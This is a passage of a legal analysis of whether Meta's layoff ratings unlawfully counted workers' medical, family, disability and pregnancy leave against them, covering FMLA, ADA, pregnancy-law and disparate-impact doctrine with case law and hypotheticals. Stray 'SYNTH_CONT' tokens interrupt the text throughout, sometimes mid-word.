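Meta could also say that managers already adjust for leave by judging people only on the weeks they worked. This would be its best answer to Ben's problem, but published accounts of its filings do not mention such an adjustment. A written policy would help Meta, though the workers could reply that their managers ignored it. The ratings would be better evidence, because they would show whether people's ratings tended to fall in the periods when they took leave and whether colleagues who worked throughout saw the same decline.

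## Whether counting absence against workers breaks the medical and family leave laws

A rating that fell because someone took leave could violate the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), even if the manager who wrote it meant no harm. The workers' complaint relies on this. Black quotes the allegation that Meta's scoring "in effect penalized" people for using their right to leave, a claim that does not depend on anyone's motive.

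The two closest precedents come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington State and seven other western states. In one, an airline fired a supervisor over her absences. In the other, a scientist on leave received a low evaluation and then lost her job in a layoff. Neither case involved a score produced by a computer that had no record of leave, so the 26 workers need arbitrators to extend the court's reasoning to such a score.

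### Who can claim, and for which leave

An employee qualifies for leave after 12 months with an employer if they worked at least 1,250 hours (about 24 hours a week) in the year before the leave. The employer must have at least 50 employees. The main reasons for leave are the birth and care of a child, adoption or fostering, the employee's own serious health condition, and the care of a spouse, child or parent with a serious health condition (Berzon, 2001, *Bachelder v. America West Airlines*).

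Fathers have the same right to this leave as mothers. That right matters for the four men in the group who took parental leave, because a healthy father's main federal claim is probably under the FMLA. A woman who has given birth can also invoke the laws on pregnancy and sex discrimination. The woman who took time off to care for a relative probably also relies mainly on the FMLA, which covers that leave if the relative was her spouse, child or parent. It does not cover the bereavement leave she took later.

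The act's 12-week limit could also matter, because many companies offer longer leave and the act doesn't protect the extra weeks. If Ben, the invented engineer, had taken 20 weeks off in one year under a company policy, the act would stop his employer from counting 12 of them against him, but he would need another law to protect the other eight.

### Interference and retaliation

The act gives employees the right to take leave and the right to return to the same or an equivalent job. An employer that obstructs either right, or penalizes someone for using it, commits *interference*. The Ninth Circuit uses *retaliation* to mean punishing someone for opposing a violation or taking part in a case about one. For example, a designer who loses her job because she took leave has an interference claim, while a colleague who loses his job because he complained about her treatment has a retaliation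 claim.

How a court labels the claim affects what a worker must prove. Several other appeals courts have treated claims like the designer's as discrimination claims, using a three-step test named after the Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas*. She would first show facts that suggest unlawful treatment. Her employer would then offer a lawful reason, and she would have to show that this reason was a pretext, meaning a false explanation hiding the real one. The neutral criteria that Linh Doan, Meta's human resources director, described under oath would help Meta under that test.

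Unlike other circuits, the Ninth Circuit doesn't use the three steps for interference claims, as the court in *Hudson v. Home Depot* pointed out. The Ninth Circuit applies a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 825.220(c), which bars employers from using the taking of FMLA leave "as a negative factor in employment actions". The regulation also bars them from counting FMLA leave under a "no fault" attendance policy, which penalizes absences regardless of the reason.

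### Penny Bachelder's absences

Penny Bachelder supervised several gates at the Phoenix airport for America West. She took five weeks of medical leave for a broken toe in 1994 and about three months of maternity leave in 1995. In January 1996, a manager brought up both leaves and some sick days in a meeting about her attendance. She then missed three weeks in February, for which she submitted doctor's notes, and a day in April when her baby was ill.

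America West fired her on April 9. Her supervisor cited 16 absences since the January meeting, poor punctuality, and her handling of the Employee of the Month program.

The airline argued that the February absences were not protected because Bachelder had used up her 12 weeks. It said it measured the 12-month period backward from each absence, so her 1995 maternity leave still counted against her allowance. But it had never told its staff about this method. Under the regulations, the employee therefore gets whichever method benefits her most. For Bachelder this was the calendar year, which gave her a new 12 weeks on January 1.

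Berzon held that a worker need only prove that protected leave was more likely than not a negative factor in the decision. America West had said that it fired Bachelder over the absences, so the court ruled in her favor on liability without a trial. The airline was liable despite its other two reasons for firing her and its belief that the leave was unprotected. An employer's good faith can reduce the damages, which are otherwise double the worker's losses, but it does not excuse the violation.

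Two of the Meta workers describe similar evidence. The engineer says he was marked down for "broken time," and the manager says his review linked his demotion to his medical leave. If the FMLA covered those absences, and the rating or demotion helped put the men on the layoff list, neither would have to prove that his supervisor disliked people who took leave.

Bachelder did not win on her 1994 and 1995 leaves, however. The trial judge found that America West had not considered them when it fired her, and the appeals court thought the evidence supported this, even though a manager had raised both leaves three months earlier. A Meta worker who took leave in 2024 will need more than proof that the company knew about it. The Ninth Circuit (2019) applied the same test when a woman named Williams sued her former employer, and the employer won.

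### Xin Liu's evaluation

The second case, *Xin Liu v. Amway Corporation* (2003), is closer to Meta's layoff. Judges Pregerson and Rymer each wrote part of the court's opinion, but they disagreed about the leave claim, on which Pregerson had the majority.

Liu was one of four scientists in her department at Amway. She began maternity leave in June 1998, and her new supervisor, Kha Tran, took over her work, which he said used 30% of his time. He repeatedly refused to extend her leave. When she told him she had been fainting, he allegedly replied, "you can't die yet", because he needed her for projects.

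Around the start of October, Tran learned that Amway would cut at least one job in the department. In mid-October, while Liu was still on leave, he gave her an overall evaluation of 2.52, the lowest in the department. Six months earlier, a previous supervisor had given her 3.1, one of the two highest scores. Tran gave her the minimum mark in several categories, including written communication, in which she had previously excelled. He gave nobody else a minimum mark that year.

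Robin Dykehouse, who was mainly responsible for choosing whom to lay off, relied on the supervisors' scores and recommendations. Liu traveled to China to care for her dying father. When she returned in November, Tran told her she no longer had a job.

A lower court ruled for Amway without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling on the leave claims, because a jury could conclude that Tran had counted Liu's leave against her in the evaluation. Pregerson also rejected Amway's argument that it could not be liable if the layoff was genuine. The court found only that Liu had enough evidence for a trial, not that Amway had broken the law.

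Dykehouse's role resembles that of Meta's business leaders, who, according to Doan, chose workers for layoff partly by their past ratings and could not see who was on leave. After *Liu*, the leaders' lack of knowledge would not be a complete defense in the Ninth Circuit if a manager who knew about a worker's leave had lowered the worker's rating because of it.

But Liu had evidence of her supervisor's attitude. He had complained about the extra work and marked her down on vague "soft skills" such as being upbeat. The majority said that subjective evaluations need careful scrutiny because an employer can more easily hide an unlawful motive behind them. A count of finished work isn't vague in this way, so a Meta worker with a friendly manager and a falling total can rely less on Liu's case. An auditor can, however, recalculate a total without the weeks of leave, which isn't possible with a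 mark for being upbeat.

Both opinions also deferred to the Labor Department's interpretation of the act, under a doctrine called *Chevron* that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Meta could argue that the negative-factor rule is now open to question, but this probably wouldn't succeed, because the Court left in place earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. Berzon also gave her own reason, which was that Congress took the ban on interference largely from labor law, where courts had long applied the same words to anything that tends to deter people from using their rights.

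### A score that never records leave

Ben's employer ranked him on 140 units of work without recording that he had been on leave for 12 of the 26 weeks. It could argue that it counted finished work without considering his leave, and that 12 weeks of idleness would have lowered his total just as much. Meta has had little need for this argument because it denies using AI-generated productivity scores, but it might need it if its managers' ratings turn out to reflect raw output.

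The regulations give the argument some support, because they sometimes let an employer count output without correcting for leave. Under 29 CFR 825.215, an employer may deny a bonus for reaching a target, such as a number of products sold, to someone who missed the target because of FMLA leave, as long as it treats people on comparable leave of other kinds the same way.

However, a bonus is extra pay for a result, while a layoff takes away the job that the act is meant to protect. The rule on "no fault" attendance policies seems like a closer comparison. These policies give a point for every absence regardless of the reason, so they are as neutral as a count of finished work, yet employers must still leave FMLA absences out. It would be strange if an employer could avoid that rule by counting missing work instead of missing days. Ben would have the same reason to cut his leave short either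 way, and Berzon said the act forbids that kind of pressure.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, came close to deciding this in *Pagel v. TIN Inc.* (2012), where an employer said it had fired a salesman for poor performance. The court said an employer need not lower its standards for the time an employee is at work, but may have to adjust them to avoid penalizing protected absence. On that reasoning, Ben would have a strong claim if his employer ranked him for layoff on a total it had not adjusted for his leave.

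The answer is less clear when leave keeps someone from learning a skill, such as using a new AI tool. An employer could call slowness with the tool a performance problem. But if workers miss a required course or cannot renew a license because of leave, the regulations require their employer to give them a reasonable opportunity to catch up after they return. A worker whose AI-adoption score fell because of leave could argue for the same treatment, although being slow with a tool is not the same as losing a qualification.

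### People Meta would have laid off anyway

Under 29 CFR 825.216(a), employees who take leave have no greater right to their jobs than if they had kept working. If Meta closed an entire team, for example, a member on parental leave would lose his job along with everyone else.

California's courts take a similar view of the state's leave law. Proskauer's *Tomlinson v. Qualcomm, Inc.* (2002) describes the case of Lona Tomlinson, whom Qualcomm laid off while she was working reduced hours as part of a family leave. She argued that people on family leave were "immune" from layoff, and lost. Lawyers for the 26 workers say Meta should have excluded people with protected leave from the selection, but neither law appears to require that, and correcting the scores would probably have been enough to comply.

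An employer that refuses to reinstate someone after leave must prove that it would have laid the person off anyway. In *Sanders v. City of Newport* (2011), an Oregon city refused to reinstate an employee after approved medical leave. The Ninth Circuit held that the city had to justify the refusal, and that the employee did not have to prove it unreasonable.

This helps people who were on leave when Meta notified them, such as Doe 4, the scientist on parental leave. Someone who returned to work a year before the layoff has already been restored to the job and must prove that the leave was a negative factor in the layoff. Doe 26 had also returned, so she would probably have to prove this too. But she had been back for less than two weeks, which would help her because the *Liu* majority treated closeness in time as evidence of a connection.

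The case is harder when a worker's leave lowered his score without changing the outcome. Suppose Carl, the slow engineer who produced 6 units a week, had also been away for 12 weeks. His total would have been 84 units, but he would also have been among the two lowest in units per week worked. The company would have laid him off whether or not it corrected for his leave.

Carl could cite Berzon, who wrote that the regulations prohibit using leave as a negative factor "at all". But America West had not seriously argued that it would have fired Bachelder anyway, so the court did not have to decide whether that would have mattered. Rymer's dissent in *Liu* is more favorable to Meta. She held that a worker who would have lost her job anyway in a genuine layoff has no right to reinstatement or compensation. An arbitrator might find that Carl's employer broke the law but award him little or nothing.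 Meta may therefore have a better defense in showing that a worker would have been near the bottom after any correction to the raw totals than in arguing that those totals are neutral.

### Proof without intent or group statistics

The FMLA gives each employee a right of their own, and in *Liu* Pregerson cited an earlier ruling that such claims do not depend on whether the employer treated one person worse than another. Doe 4 could therefore win even if Meta kept most people who had taken leave. Meta kept 13 people in his group who had taken leave, which is evidence of how its leaders behaved but does not show how his own leave affected his rating.

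The leave claims may be stronger than the disparate-impact claims, which require a comparison between groups. A worker arbitrating alone may struggle to get company-wide data, but can more easily ask for their own ratings before and after a leave. An employer cannot use business need to justify counting protected leave, and a father can bring the claim without showing that the criteria harmed men. But the leave claims offer little help to someone like Dana, whose illness slowed her down while she was at work.

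A worker in the Ninth Circuit also does not have to prove that anyone meant to punish workers for taking leave, though a hostile remark would still be useful evidence. Workers in Florida, New York and elsewhere may face a stricter test if their arbitrators follow the appeals courts there. Berzon mentions a ruling from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, that an employer was not liable because the person who fired the plaintiff did not know she was about to take leave. That ruling would fit Doan's account well. A Florida plaintiff could answer that Meta had approved the leave and that the manager who wrote the rating knew about it.

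Former Twitter employees made a similar claim after the company's mass layoffs in 2022. According to the Northern District of California's *Borodaenko v. Twitter, Inc.* (2024), they added FMLA claims and a new plaintiff, Abhijit Mehta, to their suit that December. A judge sent Mehta's claims to arbitration the following May, so the court did not decide whether the layoffs had violated his leave rights.

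### The manager's alleged warning

Discouraging someone from taking leave is also interference, whether or not the leave later affects a layoff. This is the best legal basis for a claim by the man who says his manager told him that applying for medical leave "will definitely" lead to termination. He would not have to show how Meta made its layoff list or that AI had any part in it. Others may have the same kind of claim, because Carlton Fields describes the plaintiffs as including people who tried to take leave and met with interference.

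*Liu* helps him here as well. Amway argued that Tran's refusals had not deprived Liu of any time off, because she was still on leave when she lost her job. The majority held that Tran could still have interfered by pressuring her to shorten the leave. But the Ninth Circuit (2008) rejected a claim against T-Mobile by an employee, Cooper. The company had readily approved her leave and never discouraged her from using it, though it may have been slow to give her information.

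Meta might say that it, too, had a working approval process, since its own provider had approved the man's condition. That would not answer an allegation that his manager threatened him outside that process. The remedy may be a larger difficulty, because the FMLA compensates people for losses such as wages and does not provide punitive damages. It is also unclear whether the man took the leave. If he gave it up, no absence could have lowered his scores, and he would need another explanation for his selection for layoff, such as the request itself.

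### Where state law adds something

California's family leave law generally uses the same tests as the FMLA, and the Ninth Circuit considered Liu's claims under the two laws together. But California also gives women up to four months of leave for a disability caused by pregnancy, on top of 12 weeks of family leave, so a mother could have about 29 weeks that her employer may not hold against her. The state's family leave also covers care for relatives the FMLA generally doesn't, such as siblings and grandparents. That could matter to the woman who looked after a relative, if she works in California.

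Firing someone in violation of California's leave law is also a wrongful discharge against public policy, as Pregerson noted. The worker can bring this as a separate claim, and an arbitrator can award punitive damages on it if the employer's conduct was bad enough.

Protection varies widely elsewhere. Washington, DC, allows up to 16 weeks of family leave and another 16 of medical leave over two years. New York's paid family leave covers a new baby or a sick relative but not the employee's own illness. Florida has no general family leave law for private employers, so a father there depends almost entirely on the FMLA. Bereavement leave also depends on state law. California requires employers to allow up to five days after the death of a close relative, and Illinois up to ten working days.

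## The disability and pregnancy claims

Leave law offers little to Dana, the hypothetical engineer whose illness slows her down at work, so she would have to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The ADA might not save her job either. It requires employers to help people with disabilities do their work, but employers who have given that help can usually expect the same output from them as from everyone else. Workers who were away for medical treatment probably have stronger disability claims than those who were at work but slower.

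### What each disability claim requires

The ADA protects people with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major activity, such as walking or concentrating. Congress broadened this definition with changes that took effect in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Shields v. Credit One Bank* (2022) that even a temporary impairment can qualify. The engineer who says his manager marked him down for "broken time" may therefore have had a disability while he was injured, even if he has since recovered.

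The act supports three kinds of claim that do not depend on comparing groups:

| Claim | What the worker must prove | Alleged facts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | They had a disability, could do the job's essential tasks (with accommodation if necessary), and would have kept the job but for the disability | The engineer's lower rating after his injury; the manager's demotion after medical leave |
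| Failure to accommodate | They had a disability, Meta knew they needed help, and Meta did not provide a reasonable accommodation that would have let them do the job | The man with a serious health condition to whom Meta allegedly offered nothing |
| Retaliation | They asked for or used an accommodation, and Meta would not have harmed them otherwise | A manager's alleged warning to the same man that taking leave would cost him his job |

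"But for" is a stricter test than the one for leave claims, under which a worker in the Ninth Circuit need only show that the absence was a negative factor. In *McCann v. Badger Mining Corp* (2020), as summarized by the Illinois State Bar Association, a laid-off employee with a hand disability lost because she could not show that the company would have kept her position but for her disability.

Disparate treatment also requires intent, which is hard to prove if the decision-maker didn't know about the disability. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), a company refused to rehire a man who had left after a positive drug test, citing its policy against rehiring people dismissed for misconduct. The Supreme Court held that this neutral policy was a lawful reason to reject him. It added that someone unaware of the man's addiction could not have rejected him because of it. Linh Doan's statement that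 Meta's leaders had no access to disability records would therefore be a strong answer to this claim, unless the leaders learned of a worker's condition another way or relied on a manager who had deliberately marked the worker down for it.

### Penalizing an absence caused by illness

One of the most useful precedents for Meta concerns James Matthews, a supervisor at a Commonwealth Edison power plant who had a heart attack in July 1991. He missed the rest of the year and came back part-time, at first for two hours a day. Because he had done only about half the normal work in 1991, the company rated him 4 on a nine-point scale, the lowest score that still counted as fully meeting expectations. When the company cut jobs the next summer, his supervisor ranked him as the least valuable worker, citing the rating and his reduced schedule.

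In *Matthews v. Commonwealth Edison Company* (1997), the Seventh Circuit accepted that Matthews would probably have kept his job had he not been ill, but it ruled against him. Posner wrote that the company had laid him off because of his absence, which was a consequence of his disability, and not because of the disability itself. He compared the better chance of keeping a job to a bonus for people who had worked throughout. Matthews could have argued that the rating system harmed people with disabilities more than others without a business reason, but he had not developed that argument, so the court did not consider it.

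The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA, disagrees. Its *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) describes a salesperson who takes five months of leave as an accommodation. Her employer fires everyone whose annual sales are more than 25% below the median. If she sold at the median rate during the seven months she worked, her annual sales would be about 42% below the median. The EEOC considers firing her without prorating her sales both retaliation and a denial of accommodation.

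In another of its examples, a company lays off everyone who missed more than four weeks of work in the past year. The EEOC says the company may not count five weeks that an employee took for treatment of his disability. In a footnote, the commission criticizes the *Matthews* decision, saying the court overlooked that the plaintiff's leave and shorter hours were accommodations, which "became meaningless when he was penalized for using them".

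The EEOC has the better argument, at least about accommodation. Five months of leave does little for an employee if her employer then dismisses her for low annual sales. The EEOC's use of the word "retaliation" is less convincing, since courts usually require proof that the employer acted because someone used an accommodation, and applying a formula that ignores the reason for low sales may not meet that test. The guidance is to remain in effect until the EEOC rescinds or replaces it, but it does not bind arbitrators.

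Arbitrators who follow the Ninth Circuit would have another reason to reject Posner's distinction. In *Humphrey v. Memorial Hospitals Association* (2001), a hospital fired a medical transcriptionist for lateness and absences caused by her obsessive-compulsive disorder. The court held that conduct resulting from a disability is generally part of the disability, so a jury could find that the hospital fired her because of her disability. The Supreme Court's *Raytheon* decision two years later gave employers more room to rely on neutral rules, but the Ninth Circuit has continued to apply *Humphrey*.

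Plaintiffs in Illinois have a harder case because *Matthews* is binding in the Seventh Circuit, which includes their state. They would do better to rely on the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), which did not exist when Commonwealth Edison made its layoffs. The Seventh Circuit has said that the FMLA may require employers to adjust their performance expectations to account for time on leave.

The ADA matters more once someone has been away for longer than 12 weeks. In an EEOC example, an employee needs 13 weeks of treatment. The FMLA covers the first 12, and the ADA requires the employer to allow the thirteenth unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. If Ben, the invented engineer, had taken his 20 weeks for a disabling illness, the ADA might protect the eight weeks that the FMLA does not.

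### Working more slowly because of a disability

Dividing by weeks worked corrects Ben's score but not Dana's. To move her up the ranking, her employer would have to count her 5 units a week as more than 5, and the law does not generally require that.

The EEOC's *Applying Performance and Conduct Standards to Employees with Disabilities* states that an employee with a disability must meet the same production standards as colleagues in the same job, and that lowering a standard is not a reasonable accommodation. The agency still had this guidance on its website at the end of August 2026, and its 2002 guidance takes the same position.

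One of the EEOC's examples closely resembles the workers' complaint. An employee named Nicole is rated "above average" at her annual review. The next year, she has medical problems and can't put the same time and effort into her job, but she does not ask for an accommodation. Her work suffers, and her supervisor rates her "average". The EEOC says the supervisor does not have to raise the rating, even though her disability caused the decline.

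Meta could also cite Posner, who thought comparisons between workers matter especially in a layoff, because the employer can't keep everyone who is qualified. He imagined a dyslexic worker seeking promotion to a job that involves a lot of reading. The worker could do the job, but a rival who reads faster could do it better. In Posner's view, choosing the rival is not discrimination unless the employer's real reason is a dislike of people with disabilities.

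Dana has a better case if her employer refused help that would have made her faster. In another EEOC example, Jody has to complete 30 investigations a year, and her worsening disability makes this difficult. Her agency keeps the target but relieves her of training sessions and newsletter articles, which are minor parts of her job, so she can concentrate on the investigations.

Suppose Dana's company is cutting one job instead of two and ranks people by units per week. Dana comes last with 5, behind Carl with 6. If she had asked months earlier for software that would have raised her output to 7, and the company had never replied, she would have lost her job because the company failed to accommodate her. Her claim would keep the same standard but apply it to the output she could have reached with the help the company owed her.

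Adjusting a performance measure can also be reasonable when the measure is not the work itself. The EEOC describes Rhoda, a deaf trainer who speaks through a sign language interpreter. Her supervisor normally rates trainers on how they use their voices. Because this makes no sense for Rhoda, he has to judge her delivery in other ways, such as by her body language and choice of words.

Keystrokes and AI token usage look more like Rhoda's voice than like Jody's 30 investigations. An engineer who dictates code because of a hand injury types very little, and one whose screen reader works badly with an AI tool may use few tokens. Both could write as much good code as anyone else, so changing the measure for them would not lower the standard for their work. Meta could reply that using AI has become part of the job, but then it might have to help the engineer who uses a screen reader work with the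 tool.

This argument matters only if Meta used such measures, which it denies. Meta could also argue that a worker should have asked for an adjustment earlier. According to the EEOC, an employer does not have to raise a rating or withdraw a dismissal because of a request that comes after the performance problem. That would help Meta against Doe 15, the engineer whose health condition and leave request, according to Meta, both came after his low rating. But if Meta used scores it had not disclosed, it would be unfair to blame workers for not asking for changes to a measure they didn't know about.

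### The man whose manager allegedly warned him

The accommodation and retaliation claims are strongest for the man who had disclosed a serious health condition. An employee does not need to mention the ADA to request an accommodation. The EEOC counts "I need six weeks off to get treatment for a back problem" as a request, so the man's application for medical leave would probably qualify too. If it did, Meta had to discuss with him what he needed.

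Under the ADA, an employer can offer an alternative to leave, such as lighter duties, if it would work as well. But the manager allegedly offered the man a favorable performance letter if he dropped his request, and the letter would not have helped his health. The act also forbids threatening people for using their rights, so the warning may be unlawful whatever the reason for his layoff.

How an arbitrator classifies this claim could affect its value. The Ninth Circuit held in *Alvarado v. Cajun Operating Company* (2009) that workers cannot recover emotional distress or punitive damages for retaliation under the ADA. They can recover both kinds of damages for a failure to accommodate, although an employer that made a good-faith effort to find an accommodation has a defense.

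Doe 9, the designer with an approved accommodation, has a weaker retaliation claim on the known facts. Meta says it chose Doe 9 for lacking specialized experience, and being laid off after receiving an accommodation does not show that the accommodation caused the layoff. Doe 9 would need further evidence, such as proof that Meta kept a colleague who also lacked the experience but had no accommodation.

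### The Pregnancy Discrimination Act

The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 makes pregnancy discrimination a form of sex discrimination. It also requires employers to treat women affected by pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions the same as other people who are "similar in their ability or inability to work".

The Supreme Court interpreted this requirement in *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015). Peggy Young was a UPS driver whose doctor had told her not to lift more than 20 pounds early in her pregnancy. UPS required drivers to be able to lift 70 pounds and refused to give her lighter work, but it accommodated drivers who had been injured on the job, had a disability covered by the ADA, or had lost their federal driving certification.

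The Court set out a test in stages rather than requiring UPS to give pregnant workers every allowance it gave anyone else. A worker must first show that she asked for an accommodation, that her employer refused, and that it accommodated others with a similar inability to work. The employer must then give a lawful reason for refusing, which normally can't be extra cost or inconvenience. The worker can still win by showing that the policy puts a significant burden on pregnant workers and that the employer's reason is not strong enough to justify it. For example, she might show that the employer accommodates most nonpregnant workers with lifting limits but few pregnant workers with such limits.

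This test fits the Meta workers' general theory poorly, because they allege that Meta failed to correct for *any* absence. Scores allegedly fell after vacations as well as leave, a manager allegedly marked down a man for time lost to an injury, and four of the plaintiffs are fathers. If this is true, Meta treated new mothers badly but no worse than other employees who had been away. The women would need to find someone whose absence Meta did take into account, perhaps an employee on military leave.

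A woman can also bring an ordinary disparate-treatment claim, without asking for an accommodation, by showing that Meta chose her for layoff partly because she was pregnant. This is easier to prove than a claim under the ADA because pregnancy need only have been *a* motivating factor. If Meta proved that it would have laid her off anyway, she would still win on liability but could not get damages or her job back.

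### What the newer pregnancy law adds

The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, gives women a more direct claim to an accommodation. An employer can refuse one only if it would cause undue hardship, and a woman does not have to show that her limitation is a disability or that her employer treated a colleague better.

The act also bars employers from taking adverse action against someone for requesting or using a reasonable accommodation, which can include leave to recover from childbirth. In guidance accompanying its 2024 rule on the act, the EEOC said that an employer may need to prorate an annual production standard for someone who was on leave for part of the year. The workers say Meta should have done something very similar. But the protection doesn't extend to time off to bond with a healthy baby, so it would probably cover only part of a long maternity leave.

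Women who kept working but more slowly also have more protection than Dana does. The ADA never requires an employer to remove an essential part of a job, but the newer act may require it temporarily if the woman will be able to resume that work in the near future. An engineer who can do only half her usual work in the last months of pregnancy could argue that her employer should have suspended some of her duties instead of marking her down for doing less.

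The EEOC's rule is less secure than the act. In May 2025, a federal judge in Louisiana struck down the part of the rule that required employers to accommodate elective abortions. Andrea Lucas, whom President Trump chose to chair the commission, voted against the rule in 2024 and has said she wants to revise it more widely. The commission has had enough members to do so since October 2025. A revision could remove some guidance that helps the Meta workers, but the act contains the duty to accommodate and the ban on punishing people for it, and only Congress can change the act.

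It is less clear how much proof the ban requires. A woman would have to show that Meta acted "on account of" her accommodation, and courts have had little time to decide whether an automatic drop in a rating is enough. An arbitrator could read the phrase as requiring a motive. Doan's evidence that leaders could not see accommodation requests would then help Meta here too.

### A layoff notice just before a birth

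The scientist who received her notice days before she was due to give birth could bring claims under both pregnancy laws. According to Hinckley Allen, Meta had already approved her maternity leave, so the company knew she was pregnant. The approval does not show that the person who selected her for layoff knew, although a leader who worked closely with her probably would have.

Meta sent notices to thousands of people on the same day, so the timing of hers need not have been related to the birth. Suppose that 2,500 of the 8,000 people laid off were women and that 4% of them would have a baby in a given year. That would be 100 births a year, or about two a week, so a birth within days of the notices would not be surprising.

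The date Meta selected the scientist for layoff would be more informative than the date it notified her. Doan says that Meta had made some selections by April 22, four weeks before the notices. If a leader had planned to keep her and changed the list after learning when her leave would start, that would suggest a discriminatory motive. There could be no such motive if Meta selected her before anyone involved knew she was pregnant. Her case would also be stronger if Meta kept a lower-rated colleague in the same role.

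### Broader protection under state law

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act is more generous to workers than the ADA in several ways. A condition qualifies as a disability if it limits a major life activity, while the ADA requires that it do so substantially. A worker must show that the disability was a substantial motivating factor in the layoff, which is easier than showing that Meta would otherwise have kept them. In California, an employer also commits a separate violation if it fails to discuss possible accommodations in good faith.

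Workers can also recover more money under state law. Federal law caps distress and punitive damages at a combined $300,000 per worker against an employer of Meta's size, not counting lost pay. California has no such cap for these claims.

Washington State's law protects people with temporary conditions and also uses a substantial-factor test. New York City's test is easier for workers to meet, because they need only show that discrimination played some part in worse treatment. Florida's law mostly follows the federal rules, so plaintiffs there gain less from it.

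State and local laws could make the biggest difference to the fathers. Federal law doesn't generally ban discrimination against caregivers, but New York City, Illinois and Washington, DC, do. A father in one of those places might have a discrimination claim as well as his leave claim if he can show that Meta treated him worse because he was caring for a child.

### Charges with the EEOC

Before suing under the ADA, Title VII (which includes the Pregnancy Discrimination Act) or the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, a worker must normally file a formal complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC, which can investigate and try to settle the dispute. If the agency doesn't take the case to court itself, it gives the worker permission to sue. Ortutay and Olson note that workers can still sue after the EEOC rejects their complaints.

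The FMLA does not require workers to file a charge before suing. California requires them to file one with its civil rights agency, but they can ask for immediate permission to sue. Washington State and New York laws let workers take discrimination claims straight to court.

News accounts of the Meta lawsuit do not mention any of the 26 workers filing a charge with the EEOC, but some may have, because the agency keeps charges confidential. The federal filing deadline is generally 300 days in states with their own anti-discrimination agencies, including all those where the plaintiffs live. The period starts on the day a worker learns of the layoff, not the last day of employment, so the deadline for notices sent on May 20, 2026, is March 16, 2027.

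It may be too late to challenge older events separately. If Meta demoted the manager in early 2025, for example, he could still use the demotion as evidence about his layoff, but he probably couldn't recover the lost pay under the ADA unless he had filed a charge in time. It is also uncertain how strictly an arbitrator would enforce this filing requirement. The Supreme Court held in *Fort Bend County v. Davis* (2019) that an employer can't use the requirement as a defense if it waits too long to raise it, so Meta would have to object promptly in each worker's arbitration.

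## Whether disparate-impact law reaches selection by algorithm

Most of the disability and pregnancy claims require proof that someone at Meta intentionally treated a worker worse or refused help that the law required. For a disparate-impact claim, the workers would instead have to show that Meta's selection method led to women or people with disabilities losing their jobs at a higher rate than others. Meta would then have to justify the method.

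Disparate-impact law has no exemption for scores produced by a computer. Courts have applied it to written tests, height requirements and supervisors' opinions. But the law protects women and people with disabilities, not people who take leave. That is a problem for the workers, because a large gap in layoff rates between people who took leave and everyone else can shrink to almost nothing when women are compared with men.

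### The three-step test

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had confined Black employees at a North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company dropped that policy but required a high school diploma or passing marks on two aptitude tests to transfer to a better department. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school.

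The Black workers won without proving that Duke Power meant to exclude them. As *The Roots of Disparate Impact* explains, the Supreme Court held that Congress allowed employers to use tests that reasonably measure job performance. Duke Power's requirements had no significant connection with doing the job well.

The Court later made such claims harder to win. In *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to disprove it. Congress overturned that part of the decision two years later, as HR-Guide's *EEO* notes. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the test into Title VII in three steps:

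1. The worker proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative was available and the employer refused to adopt it.

At the second step, the employer has to justify how it chose people for layoff. Meta's spending on AI may explain why it laid off 8,000 people, but not why it needed any particular method of choosing them.

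A worker who proves only disparate impact also recovers less than one who proves intentional discrimination. Under Title VII and the ADA, that worker can receive back pay and reinstatement, but punitive damages and damages for emotional distress require proof of intent.

### Which laws allow the claim

| Law | Disparate-impact claim? | What the worker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act | Yes | Women with men, or possibly women affected by pregnancy with other employees |
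| ADA | Yes | People with disabilities with other employees, unless the worker can show that a criterion screened them out individually |
| FMLA | No | Nothing; the worker shows that leave counted against them |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Yes | Groups that state law protects, including women and people with disabilities |

The workers lose little by not having a disparate-impact claim under the FMLA, because in the Ninth Circuit they can already win a leave claim without proving intent.

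The U.S. Supreme Court (2003) confirmed in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* that the ADA allows impact claims. Hernandez, whom Raytheon had refused to rehire, could not use that theory because he had raised it too late. James Matthews, the power plant supervisor who lost his job after a heart attack, had also failed to develop an impact argument. The Meta workers avoided that mistake by including the theory in their complaint.

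The ADA's disparate-impact provision is unusually useful to a worker arbitrating alone. It bans criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability" unless the employer can justify them. Because it refers to "an individual," a worker may not need group statistics. An engineer whose screen reader works badly with an AI tool could show that a token count put them on the layoff list, without knowing how the count affected anyone else. Meta would then have to show that the count was job-related and necessary, and that no reasonable accommodation would have solved the problem.

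This clause is less useful to Dana, the invented engineer whose illness limits her to 5 units of work a week. Measuring weekly output may well screen her out, but her employer can probably justify it.

Group comparisons are also harder in disability cases. Stein and Waterstone argue in *Disability, Disparate Impact, and Class Actions* that courts have narrowed both disparate-impact law and class actions, immensely disadvantaging people with disabilities. A score may affect people with different disabilities in opposite ways. Someone who cannot type for long might use more AI tokens than average, while someone with a chronic illness might use fewer, and averaging the two would hide both effects.

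### How large a gap counts

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees lays off 100 of them, and 100 of the 1,000 had recently taken leave.

| | Laid off | Kept | Layoff rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 18 | 82 | 18% | 82% |
| Did not take leave | 82 | 818 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

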